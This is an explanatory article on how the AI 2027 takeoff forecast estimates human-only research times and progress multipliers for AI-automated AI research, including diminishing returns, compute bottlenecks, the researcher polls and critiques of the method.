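# Human-only timelines in AI takeoff models, and the diminishing returns to faster thinking

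## What a human-only timeline is and why forecasters use one

A human-only timeline is an estimate of how long human researchers, without AI help or new computers, would need to get from one level of AI capability to the next. Forecasters use these estimates to predict the speed of AI takeoff, meaning the calendar time between AI that can do the work of AI researchers and AI far beyond the best humans. The human-only scenario is hypothetical, since a company that had built an AI capable of research would use it. Forecasters therefore divide the human-only estimate by how much faster they expect research to go with AI doing it to get their prediction.

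The method is best known from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from automating most research engineering to outdoing humans at everything within a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explained that pace in *Takeoff Forecast*. They split the progression into three stages and estimated that humans alone would need about 4, 19 and 95 years to complete them, or roughly 118 years of research in total (medians of skewed distributions don't add up exactly). Their median for the same progression with AI doing the research, on the same computers, was about one year.

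Fitting a century of human-only progress into a year requires an average speed-up of more than 100. But the AIs at the start of the forecast work only 30 times faster than people, and Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that they speed up progress by well under 30 times. The rest of the speed-up has to come from AI that is better at research as well as faster.

### Two estimates and a division

The first estimate, the human-only time, rests on a thought experiment. Suppose the leading AI company has just built an AI that can do all its coding, but does not use it. The company keeps the same number of human researchers and the same chips, and it may not train any new system with more total computation than it used to train that AI. The human-only time is the number of years its staff would take to reach the next milestone under these conditions.

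The ban on AI help has a few exceptions, because AI research has to involve AI. The researchers may run experiments on AI systems and use AIs to generate training data or to train a smaller model from a larger one, but they may not let an AI choose experiments, write the code for those experiments or improve the training process.

The second estimate is the progress multiplier: how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. If a company gets as much done in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without, the multiplier is 5. In the scenario the company starts at 1.5 in early 2026. The measure covers the whole research process, so the hours that researchers spend waiting for an experiment to finish count against it. (The group now calls the same quantity "AI software R&D uplift".)

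To measure how much faster an AI is, Kokotajlo and Lifland compare every AI with the same reference workforce, projected from the growth trends of the scenario's fictional leading company as if nobody had automated anything. If they used a company's actual staff instead, its multiplier would rise sharply when it laid off obsolete researchers, even if its AI hadn't changed. They call the reference workforce the least bad solution they found.

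Forecasters then divide the human-only time by how much AI speeds up research. Lifland gave an example in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, using numbers he was recalling loosely. If humans would need three years and AI makes research go five times faster, the stretch takes three fifths of a year. The published forecast is a little more elaborate, because the multiplier rises as AI improves, but this division is its core.

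The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) divided human research time by the researchers' speed in a deliberately naive extrapolation. If human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, researchers running on those computers would need 18 months for the next doubling, then 9, then 4.5, and so on, with speed reaching infinity after 36 months. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, first estimates a distance in capabilities and then calculates how fast AI development would cover it. The later forecast has the same two-part structure.

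### The four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland mark out the passage with four kinds of AI.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder and 30 times faster. On 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Meets the same standard for the whole job of AI research. |
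| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap, on a logarithmic scale, between the company's best and median researchers. Its speed and number of copies meet the same standard as before. |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceeds the best human professional by a similarly large margin at every cognitive task. |

The superhuman researcher differs from the superhuman coder mainly in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master coding first because training data for it is plentiful and programs are easier to grade than research ideas. They allow that the first AI to master coding might also have mastered the rest of the job, in which case the first stretch would take no time.

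To illustrate the logarithmic scale in the third definition with made-up numbers, suppose the best researcher at a company is worth three median ones. A gap twice as large on a logarithmic scale is a factor of three times three, so the superintelligent researcher would be worth nine of the best humans, not counting its speed or its copies. The requirements on speed and numbers are the same for the second and third milestones, so all of the progress between them is in quality.

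The "30 times faster" figure refers to how quickly the AI finishes a task, not how quickly it thinks or writes, and it excludes time spent waiting for experiments. A researcher can be 30 times faster in this sense and still spend most of the day waiting for a result.

### Software, chips and effective compute

AI improves when companies use more computing power ("compute") and when they find better algorithms and data for turning that power into capable systems, which forecasters call software progress. Forecasters combine the two into one measure, effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In Open Philanthropy's illustration, one computing operation used in training with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. A company that made this gain would have ten times the effective compute on the same chips.

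Kokotajlo and Lifland's human-only timelines assume that only software improves, while the stock of computers stays roughly fixed. This is because they are studying a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better algorithms and data. They focus on software because the feedback is quicker. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once to train a better AI, which can then look for the next algorithm, whereas a better chip design is no use until a factory has made the chips in quantity.

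Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives rough figures for these delays. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. Getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. So even if AI took over chip design on the same day as software research, the software feedback loop would run several times before the first new chips arrived.

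Because the hardware is frozen, the multiplier applies to only part of ordinary progress. The scenario writers estimate that algorithms account for about half of recent AI progress. Scott Alexander, one of those writers, calculates in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that a tenfold speed-up in algorithms with no new chips would therefore make AI as a whole improve about five times faster than usual. But real companies will keep buying chips during a takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland left this out for lack of time, which makes their forecast too slow on that point at least.

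### Three kinds of diminishing returns

Research has diminishing returns, as people who doubt fast takeoffs often say. The returns diminish in at least three ways, which enter the calculation in different places.

Ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy improvements first, and each further gain takes more work than the last. This would be true even of a single researcher working alone for a thousand years, no matter how fast they thought.

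When more people work in parallel, some of the effort is wasted because two teams try the same idea, or a third has nothing useful to do until the first two finish. Yudkowsky pointed out that Intel had not hired twice as many researchers to release new generations of chips twice as fast, presumably because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. Copies of one AI may waste more effort than people do, since they share the same blind spots.

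Fast thinkers also have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky wrote that doubling the speed of every astronomer might just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. AI researchers similarly depend on a limited stock of chips to test their ideas. Someone who works 30 times faster on the same chips has a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own working time.

Yudkowsky suggested a rough test of how much waiting slows research in a field. A laboratory that shuts down overnight so that its staff can sleep must be limited by its people, whereas astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments. By that test, AI research looks like astronomy. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's account of a typical AI company, the chips are never idle, because while one team writes code, they run another team's experiments. That is a reason to expect much less than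 a thirtyfold gain from thinking thirty times faster. Some gain is still plausible, because AI researchers, unlike astronomers, can often shrink an experiment, catch a bug before the run starts, or stop a run early once the answer is clear.

In the two-step method, the growing difficulty of ideas lengthens the human-only time, while duplication among parallel workers and waiting for experiments lower the progress multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that the multiplier accounts for compute bottlenecks but not for easy discoveries running out. The footnote doesn't mention duplication, but their estimate for the superhuman researcher includes it, since they assume that 30 times as many workers bring only about a threefold gain.

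### Why the division is legitimate

The method accounts for the fact that fast researchers use up the easy ideas fast, because the multiplier is a speed relative to human researchers. The AIs face the same diminishing returns that humans would have faced, but reach them sooner. In an example from the AI Futures Project, human researchers have been halving the cost of training a certain model every year, and AI arrives with a multiplier of 100. The cost then halves every 3.65 days, but not for long. If humans would have hit hard limits after five to ten more years of work, the AIs hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

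Lifland made the same point on AXRP, saying that the division compares humans and AI at the same stage of diminishing returns. Comparing them at different stages would be misleading, because an AI that made research a million times faster would achieve very little if the algorithms were already close to perfect, but the same AI would transform the field today.

This mistake is easy to make, and his own group made it. *AI 2027* came with a separate model for the years before the superhuman coder, in which an AI that doubled research speed would double the growth rate of software efficiency for as long as it stayed in use. That amounts to assuming that ideas never get harder to find. The group corrected the error in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the simulation that replaced both older models that December, which is one reason its forecast date for the superhuman coder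 became several years later. The takeoff forecast didn't have this flaw, because its human-only time already included the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The division assumes that humans would eventually reach the milestone on their own. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that AIs will at some point make discoveries that people could never have made, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees could not have made. For such a discovery, the human-only time and the multiplier are both infinite, so dividing one by the other gives no forecast. They write that they aren't sure how to handle this. The problem matters little for the stretch from coder to researcher, where the goal is an AI as good as existing people, but it matters much more for the last stretch.

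### What forecasters gain from it

An alternative is to fit a growth model to past data on algorithmic efficiency and extrapolate. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this a useful complement but don't want to rely on it alone. Efficiency data measure how much less computing power the algorithms of 2025 need to match the AI of 2015, but not how much more the algorithms of 2015 would need to match the AI of 2025, and for some abilities no amount might be enough. Estimating directly how long it would take to build an AI with a particular set of skills avoids this problem, at least in principle.

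A human-only timeline also lets forecasters reason from past progress. They can look at how long human researchers took to get past earlier obstacles in AI, which they can't do for superhuman researchers, and ask whether the next obstacle looks bigger or smaller.

The drawback is that a human-only timeline is a judgement about an experiment no one will ever run. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuition. Lifland is less happy with the human-only years than with the forecast's other input. He told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness is that it is hard to know even how to ask about them.

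## Forecasters' judgement: how long humans alone would need

The 2025 takeoff forecast gives three human-only estimates, of about 4, 19 and 95 years. The forecasters guessed the first, which is how long humans alone would need to get from an AI that can do all the coding to one that can do all the research, and calculated the other two largely from it. Most of the century of human research in the forecast therefore follows from that one guess.

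### Four years from coder to researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland listed four things a superhuman coder might still lack and gave each a probability and a time. The ranges are 80% intervals, which leave a 10% chance on each side.

| What separates the coder from the researcher | Probability | Human-only time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| Skills that need new training environments, at no extra cost in computing power | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
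| Skills that need new training environments and more computing power | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| An unsolved scientific problem | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The first possibility gets 15% mostly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate. An AI might pick up research skills while learning to code superbly. Great scientists and great engineers might also rely on the same general habits, such as noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know.

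In the second and third cases, the AI lacks research skills because its training never exercised them. The company would then have to build new training environments, meaning practice tasks with a way to score the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest putting the AI in charge of a team of superhuman coders and asking it to replicate a paper, beat a published result, or predict how an experiment will turn out. They also suggest taking an AI whose training data ends six months ago and asking it to predict the most promising breakthroughs since then.

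Answers to questions like these are hard to grade. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that this could be a huge obstacle, but point out that coding has the same problem. No automatic test can tell whether a program captures what a scientist wanted, and by assumption the company has already trained an AI that writes such programs. Whatever worked for coding might, with some tinkering, work for research.

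Schwarz, in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, was less hopeful about tasks without quick feedback. He argued that if a software task takes a person six months, and researchers need that long to produce examples or check the output, it is hard to see how anyone could build an AI for the task in much less than six months. He was writing about the superhuman coder, but it often takes longer than six months to tell whether a research project was worthwhile. His argument is compatible with an estimate of one to four years, though it makes the lower end look optimistic.

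The two training cases differ in how much computation the new environments need. If they need little, the company only needs time to design, build and test them. But the AI might be able to learn research only by running large teams of agents through projects that would take years, whereas the coder's practice projects took months. That training would exceed the thought experiment's limit on computation, so the company would have to wait until its researchers found algorithms efficient enough to fit within it. This is why the estimate rises to around five years.

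The fourth possibility is that the coder's way of learning is wrong for research. A scientist has to learn a lot from a few examples, and perhaps the coder's design doesn't allow for that however much it practises. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such a problem to take years but not decades to solve, because the field has overcome similar ones. Their example is game-playing AI. By their count, it took about a decade to get from AlphaGo, which beat champions at Go, to EfficientZero, which needed far less practice. This is thin evidence, because it is only one case and the problem is one that researchers are known to have solved.

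Combining the cases gives a 15% chance of zero years and otherwise a median of 4 years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10. Including the 15% lowers the median to about 3.4 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not explicitly allow for ideas getting harder to find on this stretch, but hoped their intuitions about how long it would take already accounted for this.

The upper end is less certain than it looks in the table. Weighting the cases by their probabilities gives a 90th percentile of about 12 years, which the forecasters' smooth curve lowers to 10. Later in the same document, they give a 90th percentile of 20 years for this stretch.

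The estimate also assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that most obstacles big enough to rule out a superhuman researcher in 2027 would have ruled out the coder too. This seems right, but it means the four-year estimate is for a world in which coding turned out to be easy to automate, so someone who expects the coder in 2035 has no particular reason to adopt it.

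### Nineteen years to a superintelligent researcher

For the second stretch, the forecasters used a formula instead of guessing. They assumed that the value of researchers' work at the leading company follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). They also assumed that each doubling of the total research effort spent on AI software multiplies the value of an AI's work by the same factor. Going from 10 to 20 years of accumulated research would then improve the AI by the same factor as going from 20 to 40.

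By definition, the superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median. So getting from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one should take twice as many doublings of effort as getting from an automated median researcher to the superhuman one.

The forecasters needed two numbers to use this. The first is the amount of research behind an automated median researcher, which they put at about 10 years of work at the 2025 pace. They call this a quick estimate. The second is the extra research needed to get from there to the superhuman researcher, which can be called x. The total effort at that point is T = 10 + x, so effort has grown by a factor of T/10. Twice as many doublings means growing by that factor twice over, which takes the total to T × (T/10)². Subtracting the research already done gives the time for the second stretch:

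years needed = T × (T/10)² − T

The forecasters' median for x is 5 years. They started with the four years from coder to researcher and added a little because an automated median researcher would probably arrive slightly before the superhuman coder. With x = 5, T is 15 and T/10 is 1.5. The total grows by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 to 33.75 years, so the second stretch takes 18.75 years, or about 19.

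| x, years from automated median researcher to superhuman researcher | T, total effort so far | Growth in effort still needed | Years to superintelligent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1.21 times | 2.3 |
| 5 | 15 | 2.25 times | 19 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 times | 60 |
| 25 | 35 | 12.25 times | 394 |

The forecasters gave x an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. Because a larger x always gives a longer second stretch, the first and last rows of the table should give the ends of the 80% interval for the result. They are close to the published interval of 2.3 to 380 years, which came from a simulation.

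Under the formula, diminishing returns account for nine of the 19 years, because each doubling of the total takes longer than the last. If research never got harder, covering twice the distance would take twice as long, or 10 years. At x = 25, work that would otherwise have taken 50 years takes almost 400.

Some of the inputs are rough. The forecasters say that the automated median researcher would arrive up to three months before the coder, and that this is worth up to three years of human research because AI is making progress five times faster by then. But three months at five times the speed is only 15 months. The salaries they looked at suggest that the lower half of the distribution is more tightly packed than in a lognormal, probably because companies don't hire people below a certain level, but they ignored this for lack of time. They also treated the 10 years as exact, though plausible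 changes in x have a much larger effect than changes in this number. With x = 5, a starting total of 20 years would shorten the second stretch to 14 years, and a starting total of 5 would lengthen it to 30.

### The returns implied by the guess

Growth models of AI research describe diminishing returns with a number called r, which is how many times AI research ability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, AI that improves itself on fixed hardware improves faster and faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about x implies a value for r, though they didn't measure it.

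With x = 5, effort grows from 10 to 15 years between the median researcher and the superhuman one, a factor of 1.5 or about 0.6 doublings. Based on a small survey of AI researchers, the forecasters estimated that research output grows about fivefold over the same step, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an r of about 4, so each doubling of effort makes the AI 16 times better at research.

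With x = 10, effort doubles exactly once and r is 2.3. At the ends of the forecasters' interval, x = 1 implies an r of about 17 and x = 25 implies about 1.3. For r to fall to 1, humans would have to need 40 years for this step, which has only about a 5% chance under the distribution for x. So the forecasters implicitly come close to assuming that self-improvement accelerates, at least on this stretch, because they expect the researcher to arrive within a few years of the coder and to be about five times better than a median researcher.

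An r of 4 is higher than estimates based on data about algorithmic efficiency, mainly because Kokotajlo and Lifland give more weight to new abilities. Their example is that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without playing as well as the best chess programs.

The returns also fall as the forecast goes on. The AI Futures Project later said that the model effectively used an r of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another. Comparing the growth in AI's effect on research speed with the growth in effort gives similar values for the last two stretches. On the last stretch, returns are still high enough for self-improvement to accelerate in the median case, but not by much.

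### Ninety-five years to superintelligence

To estimate the last stretch, the forecasters used the previous one as a unit, which they call a jump. They saw two gaps. The AI's lead has to hold against whole professions instead of one company's staff, which they guessed was a bit less than one jump. It also has to extend from AI research to every other cognitive task, which they guessed was about half a jump. That came to 1.25 jumps, which they raised to 1.5, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5, because they expected r to change along the way. (They write that it will increase, but elsewhere they say it falls, and only a falling r would justify the adjustment.)

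By the same arithmetic, with x = 5, humans have done 33.75 years of research by the time they reach the superintelligent researcher, and each further jump multiplies the total by 2.25. One and a half jumps multiply it by about 3.4, to 114 years, so those jumps take about 80 years. The forecasters' simulation, which varies both the number of jumps and x, gives a median of 95 years and an 80% interval of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years.

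Taken literally, the forecasts give a 10% chance that human researchers would need more than a million years. Nobody has a considered opinion about research projects of that length. The figure is so large because the number of jumps is an exponent in the formula and the forecasters are very unsure of it. If the number of jumps rises from 1.5 to 7.5 and x stays at 5, the last stretch takes about 15,000 years. If x rises from 5 to 25 and the number of jumps stays at 1.5, it takes about 18,000 years. If both are at the top of their ranges, it takes around 60 billion years.

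The sensible reading of the tail is that software progress might nearly stop before superintelligence, and that any further progress would require more computing power, which the thought experiment rules out. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the 90th percentile is probably too high, but they consider it at least conceivable that progress from software alone would slow this much.

No plausible speed-up from AI removes this tail. At 2,000 times the speed, research that would take humans a million years still takes 500. This is why the forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028 but its 90th percentile is after 2100. People who quote only the median of about one year omit that the same calculation gives a more than 10% chance that superintelligence won't arrive this century if computing power doesn't increase.

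### A second group of forecasters

Kokotajlo and Lifland also collected estimates from forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Four of them estimated the calendar time from coder to researcher. Three estimated both the human-only time and the calendar time for the next stage, assuming that the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027.

| Estimate in years: median (range) | Kokotajlo and Lifland | FutureSearch |
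|---|---|---|
| Coder to researcher, calendar time | 0.3 (0 to 0.95) | 0.55 (0 to 2.1) |
| Researcher to superintelligent researcher, human-only | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 11.5 (1.75 to 27) |
| Researcher to superintelligent researcher, calendar time | 0.3 (0.04 to 56) | 1 (0.1 to 2.1) |

FutureSearch, which has a reputation as the more cautious group, says in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) that these developments will come much later than in the scenario. Its forecasters thought humans alone would need less time for the second stretch than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but they expected AI to help less. Dividing the medians gives an AI speedup of about 60 times for Kokotajlo and Lifland and about 12 times for FutureSearch. The lower figure fits FutureSearch's main objection, that real-world experiments take weeks, months or years to give results, however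 fast the researchers think.

The upper ends of the two human-only ranges, 27 and 380 years, are even further apart than the medians. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula, 27 years corresponds to an x of a little over 6, which they would consider an ordinary outcome. So the FutureSearch forecasters seem either to have been much surer about x or not to have believed diminishing returns would compound in this way.

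The medians are within a factor of two of each other, which is mildly reassuring. But they come from only three people, and FutureSearch had worked with the AI Futures Project on another part of *AI 2027*, so the groups weren't fully independent. The forecasters also disagreed more about the period before the superhuman coder, for which there is more evidence. One step in that period was for AI to learn to work without ready-made feedback such as software tests. Schwarz reports that FutureSearch expected this to take 18.3 months and the AI Futures forecasters 4.5. If informed people disagree by a factor of four about a problem that researchers are already working on, there is reason to be at least as unsure about the human-only times for later periods.

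### How much depends on the first guess

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, made the most direct criticism of the takeoff estimates. Its writer admired the forecast's thoroughness but found that it relied on many intuitive leaps, mostly "in serial rather than parallel". When each guess builds on the last, the errors add up instead of partly cancelling, as they do when forecasters estimate one quantity in several independent ways. The final result therefore deserves less confidence than any single step. The essay's main example was the last stretch, with its guesses about the two gaps and the size of each. The writer called the argument for the 95 years too confusing to interpret.

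The human-only times fit this description better than the rest of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland used three methods to estimate how much a superhuman researcher would speed up progress, but only one for each human-only time. Because the second and third estimates build on the first, they magnify any mistake in it. The table below shows the effect of halving or doubling the first estimate while everything else stays the same, using 1.5 jumps for the last stretch.

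| Coder to researcher | Researcher to superintelligent researcher | Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9 years | 26 years | 37 years |
| 4 years | 19 years | 80 years | 103 years |
| 8 years | 50 years | 402 years | 460 years |

All three versions of the first guess fall well within the forecasters' 80% interval, but the totals differ by a factor of more than 12. "About a century" is therefore a weak claim, even if one accepts the method.

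The AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that the old forecast "crudely estimated" r by working backwards from the first human-only time, so r = 4 can't be used to check the four-year guess. An independent estimate of r could test that guess. If r were 2 and the fivefold gain were right, x would be about 12 years and the second stretch would take about 89 years instead of 19.

In the discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the forecasters agreed with all of the essay's argument that the forecast was weak evidence for any particular date. The forecasters count the gap between AI research and other fields as only half a jump because they expect skill at AI research to mostly transfer. A reader thought this claim was badly under-argued for something so important. A forecaster replied that planning and acting over long periods should carry over from one field to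 another, and that an AI which learns efficiently could quickly pick up whatever else it needed to know. He conceded that they hadn't got around to justifying the step thoroughly.

The essay also raised the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. According to the LessWrong discussion and the critic's follow-up, Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, Kokotajlo thought this a reasonable criticism to the extent that the forecast resembles a plan. One LessWrong commenter said the fallacy shouldn't affect the estimate of how much faster AI works than humans, since surprises would delay both, but that it does apply to the human-only years. The commenter added that those years are already quite long.

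Another forecaster replied that allowing more time for unexpected delays would have made his own earlier forecast even worse. Three years earlier, his median date for human-level AI had been around 2060, and he had since moved it to about 2031. His reply is fair for AI forecasts in general but applies less to this estimate, because most of his revision concerned AI catching up with people at familiar tasks, and no one has a track record of predicting how long it takes to get far beyond human level.

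Part of the disagreement was about what a superhuman researcher is. The critic had pictured an AI that does the work of someone with a doctorate in machine learning, and was startled when a commenter said that it would probably have to match the best human experts at basically everything except vision. The definition covers everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies do to improve their AIs' research abilities. The critic listed designing evaluations, cleaning data and managing training runs among these tasks, and each additional skill could turn out to be hard. When the commenter suggested that the critic's main objection was that the human-only times were too short, the critic agreed.

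Second Thoughts adds that AI developers learn a lot from seeing their products used. Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, rented a parking lot in San Francisco and found out only afterwards that its idle cars honked at one another all night. An AI company rushing through the last stretch would have to make its AI superhuman at business strategy without much chance to run a business. Customers and businesses don't respond hundreds of times faster because researchers work that much faster, so this objection has more force against the one-year forecast than against the 95-year one, which would leave human researchers plenty of time to learn from the world.

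In their December 2025 disclaimer, Kokotajlo and Lifland called their reliance on intuition unfortunate but necessary, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate takeoff speeds conclusively. The lack of evidence is a good reason to guess, but it doesn't make the guesses more reliable. They also said they had no time to estimate each number independently, and that if the forecast represents one person's view, it is closer to Kokotajlo's.

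Lifland said on AXRP, in the episode released in August 2026, that Kokotajlo had some ideas about the human-only years and that he himself had roughly extrapolated from them to the other milestones. By then Lifland was using the newer simulation, and his median for getting from an AI that can replace a company's coders to superintelligence had grown to two years, with an 80th percentile of ten years or perhaps a bit more. Some of the increase in the median is because this starting point is a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder.

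## Surveys and thought experiments: what faster thinking is worth

The forecast combines the human-only years with a progress multiplier, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at 25 for the superhuman researcher. With 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers, the company has 900 times as much labour, all of it first-rate, but its software improves only 25 times faster. Much of this gap comes from the limited supply of chips for experiments. The forecasters used two informal polls to help estimate the effect of that limit.

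### A thirtieth of the computing power

Researchers who work 30 times faster with the same chips have a thirtieth as much experiment compute for each hour of their own time. They would still make progress 30 times faster if research needed no experiments, but no faster than before if it consisted only of waiting for experiments.

One can estimate where AI research lies between these extremes by asking researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their usual compute. Their answer, q, is the fraction of their normal pace they would keep, so q = 0.4 means 40%. The calculation assumes that each further tenfold cut multiplies their pace by q again, so with a hundredth of the compute they would keep q² of their normal pace. In general, with 1/s of the usual compute they would keep s^(−β) of it, where β = −log₁₀ q.

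That is the pace per hour of the researcher's own time. Someone sped up s times gets through s of those hours for every hour on the clock, so:

progress multiplier = s × s^(−β) = s^(1−β)

With q = 0.4, β is about 0.4 and the exponent is about 0.6, so researchers who work 30 times faster make progress about 7.7 times faster. Each doubling of their speed multiplies their rate of progress by about 1.5. To make progress 30 times faster through speed alone, they would have to work about 280 times faster.

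Kokotajlo and Lifland print 7 instead of 7.7 because of an arithmetic slip. Their footnote gives the remaining pace with a thirtieth of the compute as 22%, but the formula beside it gives 26%. The difference matters little compared with the uncertainty about q.

| q, pace with a tenth of the compute | β | Progress from 30 times the speed | Progress from each doubling of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 14 times | 1.7 times |
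| 0.5 | 0.30 | 11 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 7.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 2.8 times | 1.2 times |

### The polls behind q

The larger poll, on Twitter, had 185 responses but was about having ten times more compute. About a quarter of respondents thought this would make their research less than 20% faster, and 37% thought it would more than double their pace. The median speedup was between 1.2 and 2 times, towards the high end. This is useful background, but researchers who think faster have less compute per hour of thought.

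Only the other poll, of AI safety researchers on Slack, used the right question. Kokotajlo and Lifland give its sample size as six. The median answer was that having a tenth of the compute would slow work to 60% of its pace, and answers ranged from 20% to 100%. One respondent gave separate figures for theoretical and experimental work, which the forecasters counted as two answers. Without the theoretical one, the median would be about 50%.

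The forecasters then lowered q from 0.6 to 0.4, because people at leading AI companies probably depend more on compute than the respondents did. The direction seems right, but the size of the adjustment is a guess, and it nearly halves the gain from speed, from 14 times to 7.7. The value of 0.4 is therefore based mostly on the forecasters' judgement and only slightly on the poll. They claim only that the surveys are better than nothing.

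They also disagreed about whether to adjust for AIs working around the clock. An AI that is 30 times faster during working hours is arguably 60 or 100 times faster overall. Lifland would have raised the 7 to about 10 to account for this. Kokotajlo wanted to keep it at 7, partly because he didn't trust extrapolating that far from a poll about a tenfold cut. The formula gives 12 for 60 times the speed and 16 for 100 times.

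Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, arrived at a similar exponent without the polls. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guesses that the pace of AI research is proportional to labour speed to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. By his formula, staff who work 4 times faster make progress about 2.15 times faster, and staff who work 30 times faster would make progress about 6.5 times faster. He also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those, the 30-fold speedup would make progress 2.8 or 11 times faster, a range almost as wide as the table's.

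### Faster people and more people

Greenblatt's formula is about what he calls serial labour acceleration, which is how many times faster a company's staff would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, for the company to be equally happy without its AIs. He distinguishes this serial speed-up from a parallel speed-up, which is how many times more staff the company would want in exchange for its AIs. He also warns against using the share of work that AIs do, because AIs might do 90% of the work and still be worth much less than a tenfold serial speed-up.

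In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes a tenfold serial speed-up as a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. The speed-up is worth much more than giving each researcher nine colleagues. She also uses a simpler exponent of 0.5, under which labour has to speed up by the square of the desired gain, so tripling the pace of software progress would take researchers who are nine times faster.

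Making researchers faster is worth more than adding researchers because many discoveries depend on earlier ones, a property that Yudkowsky calls serial causal depth. A faster researcher gets to the next discovery sooner, whereas an extra researcher may have to wait for someone else's discovery. Yudkowsky thought human science had gained far more from extra decades than from extra scientists.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against the world. More than fifty thousand people voted on moves over the internet, with the majority deciding, and together they played much better than any of them could have alone. Kasparov still won, but Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' forum, which weakens the example. Yudkowsky attributed much of this inefficiency to slow human communication and thought that it might be less of a problem for AIs,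 which can copy skills from one to another.

He put pure mathematics at the opposite extreme from astronomy, because almost nothing limits progress there except the speed of thought, so q would be close to 1. Where instruments slow researchers down, fast thinkers have a strong reason to work on faster instruments. In AI research, that could mean finding ways to run experiments with less compute.

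### From 7 to 25

Superhuman researchers also outnumber the human staff and are better at the job, so Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted their figure of 7 in three steps.

| Change | Effect on the pace (range) |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster | 7 |
| There are 30 times as many of them | × 3 (1.5 to 6) |
| All of them are as good as the best human researcher | × 2.5 (1.25 to 5) |
| They are near-copies of one another | × 0.25 to 0.95 |
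| Superhuman AI researcher | 26 (8 to 139) |

They estimated the factor of 3 by thinking about what so many extra workers could do when chips are scarce. The workers could put 30 times as much thought into designing each experiment, watch it as it runs, and stop it once the next one seems more valuable. They could also pursue work that needs few chips, such as theory. Taken literally, a factor of 3 means that each doubling of the workforce makes progress only about 1.25 times faster, while each doubling of speed makes it 1.5 times faster.

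To estimate the effect of research quality, the forecasters asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. They had expected 4 times faster, but the median of eight replies was 6.25. Because a real company already has some excellent researchers, the forecasters credited the AI with only half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, or 2.5 times (the square root of 6.25).

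They call their figure for the loss from lack of diversity (the blind spots that copies share) a wild guess. On average it cuts the total roughly in half, from 52 to 26, so it matters as much as the shading of q. Correcting the arithmetic error would raise the total to about 29. With everything else the same, the total would be about 52 if q were 0.6 and about 10 if q were 0.2.

### Listing the savings one by one

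The forecasters had first tried to estimate the multiplier by listing the ways AI could save time and compute, which is how they got 5 for the superhuman coder. They reckon that coding would go about 100 times faster, while waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next would take about as long as before.

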